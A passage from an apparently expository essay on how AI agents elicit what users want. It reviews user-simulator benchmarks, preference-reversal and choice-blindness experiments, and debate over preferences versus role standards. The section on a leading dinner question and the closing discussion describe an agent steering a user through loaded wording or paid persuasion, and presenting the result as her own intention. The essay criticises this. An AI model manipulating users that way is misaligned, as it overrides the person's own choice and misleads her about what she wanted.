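Simulated customers also tend to give too much information at once. One might open with a name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a real customer would say only that she needs help with a return. An agent that gets every detail in the first message has nothing to ask about, so these simulators make clarifying questions look less necessary than they are. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found a similar difference in another setting. Its simulated users described their own next action in 23.8% of their remarks, while people did so in 1.3% (about two of 154).

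Making simulators more realistic is difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Success rates were lower with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real customers, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

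Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate an agent's success with real people. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With the US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

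These errors partly cancel out in the average. The simulated success rate averaged 50% over the 18 tasks by design, close to the 45.2% for Americans, but the average gap at each level was 15.1 points. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably chance, since an agent that can do a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because the agent averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks and a repeat should have moved the result towards that.

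A single correction would not fix the problem either. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. The same agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four models played the customer.

In both studies, however, the participants were role-playing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of the human customers had presumably misread or forgotten part of their assigned goal, which is less likely when someone is returning her own shoes. The studies show how people and models differ in pursuing the same written goal, but not how well an agent identifies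 a person's own goal.

Even when participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study were assigned goals, their judgments often differed from the results of the official check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

### Sounding like a person

Some comparisons with real users support the use of simulators. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators received profiles of real users, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with a real user. They mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

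A simulator can sound like a person while pursuing a different goal from the real user's. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulators to test whether four existing sets of measures would give the faulty simulators lower scores. The faults included replacing the user's goal, removing requirements, and telling the simulator to approve broken work. The best two sets, adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, detected six faults each, and both missed the replaced goal. Another set almost always scored groups of simulated users higher when they were told to approve broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed these measures to fill the gaps in the existing ones.

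Unrealistic simulators also affect training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was a model told to play a user, the trained assistant beat the original 51% of the time, no better than chance. With a simulator trained on real users' messages, the assistant won 58% of the time. Training on simulated conversations can work, as it did for CollabLLM, which helped real writers, but an assistant that succeeds with a simulator may not succeed with real users.

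### What an authentic answer requires

A perfectly lifelike simulator would still start with a fixed wish. The 2024 phrase "authentic human intentions" suggests that people do too. For an answer to reveal such an intention, four conditions have to hold:

1. The person had the intention before the agent asked.
2. The person can report it.
3. The question did not change it.
4. The person would still endorse it after seeing the result.

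If Ruth tells her agent that she can't eat shellfish, her answer easily meets all four conditions, but her choice between two restaurants she has never visited may meet none. Psychologists have found cases where each condition fails, though the evidence is stronger for some kinds of decision than others.

### Preferences formed while answering

In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct preferences while answering a question, instead of recalling ones they already have. His main evidence is that two equivalent ways of asking can produce opposite answers.

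In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one priced the riskier one higher. This happens because, when setting a price, people start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk, while when choosing, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

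An agent would record a preference for the safer bet if it asked these people to choose, and for the riskier bet if it asked for prices. The economists Grether and Plott tried to eliminate this reversal, partly by offering better incentives, but failed. Later experiments did eliminate it in markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results, and paid heavily for inconsistency.

Slovic applies this account to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, but it can also apply to ordinary purchases. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75%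 after an explanation. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it doesn't show how long these preferences lasted.

The researchers then built a shopping test around this finding, in which simulated customers can answer some questions only after the agent has shown them examples or explained something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given every preference at the start, but after a conversation of up to five turns, the customer ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested routinely offered explanations. Even in this test, the right item was fixed before the conversation began, because it was one that a real person had bought or rated highly. The simulated customers discover preferences that match it and can't develop different ones.

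### What people can report

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known challenge to self-reports in 1977, when they argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts their experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

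This evidence casts more doubt on people's stated reasons than on their stated wishes. A woman can be wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings and still be right that she wants them. The finding is therefore most serious for an agent that asks people why they made a choice and then uses the stated reason to predict other choices.

People can often report such reasons, however. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw the same choices estimated the weights less accurately, so participants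 probably weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. Participants were less accurate about how they had chosen, such as whether they had considered only one attribute.

Unlike someone writing a prompt, the participants had a list of attributes to rate. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which as few as two of a person's choices predicted their other choices as well as their written prompt did. Its participants often misjudged which method worked better, much as GATE's participants had overestimated their own prompts. Ruth's agent might therefore learn more by having her choose between two available tables than by asking her to describe the ideal one.

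### How asking changes the answer

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues studied what happens when people receive something they did not choose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their first experiment. In each of 15 trials, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

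This effect is called choice blindness, though some people may notice more than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence of this from people's behaviour and pupil size. The swap can also affect later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes studies in which people liked the rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their own choice.

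Wu tried the same trick with 50 people who were comparing pairs of chatbot answers, and they detected only 9% of 200 swaps. Wu argues that this casts doubt on the ratings used to train language models, but each swap came after the person had clicked on the answer they preferred, so the original ratings may have been sound. The result is more troubling for agents that ask users to confirm the agent's memory of earlier choices. If Ruth's agent wrongly tells her that she chose the garden last time, she may agree and even explain why she chose it.

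Honest questions can also change how people respond to what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each decision came with three stated requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. It gave every participant three answers written in advance, two of which broke one of the requirements.

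| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant's answers followed the preferences people had just stated, whereas without questions it had chosen between the options at random. But people were also more likely to miss a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock herself might receive a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although she needed it within one. After questions, participants accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. They pointed out 23% of the mistakes on topics it had asked about and 37% of the others.

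### A leading question about dinner

Suppose Ruth's restaurant offers its usual menu and a tasting menu, which costs £30 more per person and takes three hours. The agent asks, "Since your sister is visiting, shall I book the tasting menu to make the evening special?" Ruth says yes. If the agent had asked, "Is the usual menu fine, or do you want to pay £30 more each for a three-hour dinner?", she would have chosen the usual menu.

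Both questions are accurate, but one gives only a reason for the tasting menu and the other gives only its drawbacks. Whichever question the agent asks, Ruth's answer looks like an intention the agent has recovered. The agent might even store a note that she prefers tasting menus on special occasions.

Suppose that 100 customers are in Ruth's position. Thirty already want the tasting menu, 30 already want the usual one, and 40 are undecided and choose whichever the question's wording favors. Seventy would choose the tasting menu if asked the first question, and 30 would if asked the second. Of those 70, only 30 (43%) wanted the tasting menu beforehand.

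A developer who didn't know these numbers could ask a random half of the customers one question and the other half the other. The difference between the two results, 70% − 30% = 40 percentage points, estimates the smallest possible share of customers whose answer depends on the wording. This wouldn't work for Ruth alone, because she would remember the first question when she heard the second. The agent can instead mention the occasion, the price and the length together before asking. If she is undecided, this gives her a fair basis for forming an intention, though it won't reveal an earlier one.

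Tests with simulated users can easily miss this problem. If a simulated Ruth sticks to the "usual menu" in her file, she will say no to the leading question and the agent will book correctly. The question does harm only when it can sway the user, and researchers usually write simulated users who can't be swayed.

### Endorsement after the fact

A method for recovering intentions can be useful even if the person had no prior intention. Ruth may not be able to say what she wants in a toast to her sister, but she can strike out a joke about the divorce as soon as she reads it in the agent's draft. Similarly, many of Saracay and colleagues' participants needed to see some sweaters before they could state a preference.

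Corrections may also be better informed than answers given in advance. After one tasting menu, Ruth knows what three hours at the table feels like, so her complaint that it was too long is better evidence of what she wants for the next booking than her earlier agreement to it.

This works only if Ruth examines the result. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted many answers that broke the stated requirements, especially after questions that made them feel understood. People may also defend an outcome they didn't choose, as in the choice-blindness experiments. A quick "looks good" from Ruth therefore doesn't prove that the agent booked what she wanted.

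Another reply is to stop assuming that the person's intention exists before the agent asks, and to aim for a choice that the person would endorse after careful thought. Slovic quotes an earlier proposal that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". An agent would then tell the person about the main alternatives, show the likely result, and check that the choice stays the same when the question is reworded or asked again a few days later. That is too much work for booking dinner but reasonable for choosing an apartment.

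An agent could also obtain endorsement through skilful persuasion. Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If doctors help to form their patients' preferences by the way they explain a treatment, they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient, but MacLean offers no simple rules for this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences cannot be the whole standard, because a system could meet it by shaping what people want. It would help to require also that Ruth still approve after learning how the agent phrased its question and why. If a restaurant had paid the agent to recommend the tasting menu, the recommendation would probably fail that test.

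### Beyond preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, challenges the assumption that preferences are the right target for AI alignment. It argues against a group of views it calls preferentism. One is that an AI system serving a single person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. Another is that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

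"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that preferences depend on values and reasons, which a ranking of options leaves out. Some values may also not be comparable on a single scale, as when someone has to weigh a career against a friendship. The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but gives no criteria for which ones are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, instead of preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

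Suppose Ruth tells her agent to reserve tables at four restaurants under false names, so she can choose one on the evening itself. An agent that only matched her preferences would do it, but a good human assistant would refuse because three restaurants would be left with empty tables.

One answer is that role standards don't remove the need to find out what a person wants. The standards for a booking assistant could forbid false names and leading questions, and require confirmation before the agent pays a deposit. But the agent can't learn from them how many people are coming on Friday. Finding out is part of its role, so it would still need methods for eliciting intentions within the limits the standards set.

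A defender of preferences could also replace people's actual preferences with those they would have after learning the relevant facts and answering fair questions. This deals with many of the psychological findings, but the defender must then say which questions are fair. Ruth's own preferences can't fully settle that, because her answer may depend on how somebody asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the stronger case here, because fair questioning is a standard for the agent's conduct.

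Their proposal only partly avoids the problem, because wording can also sway the people who negotiate the standards. But in a public negotiation, others can notice and object to a loaded question, which they can't do when Ruth is alone with her agent.
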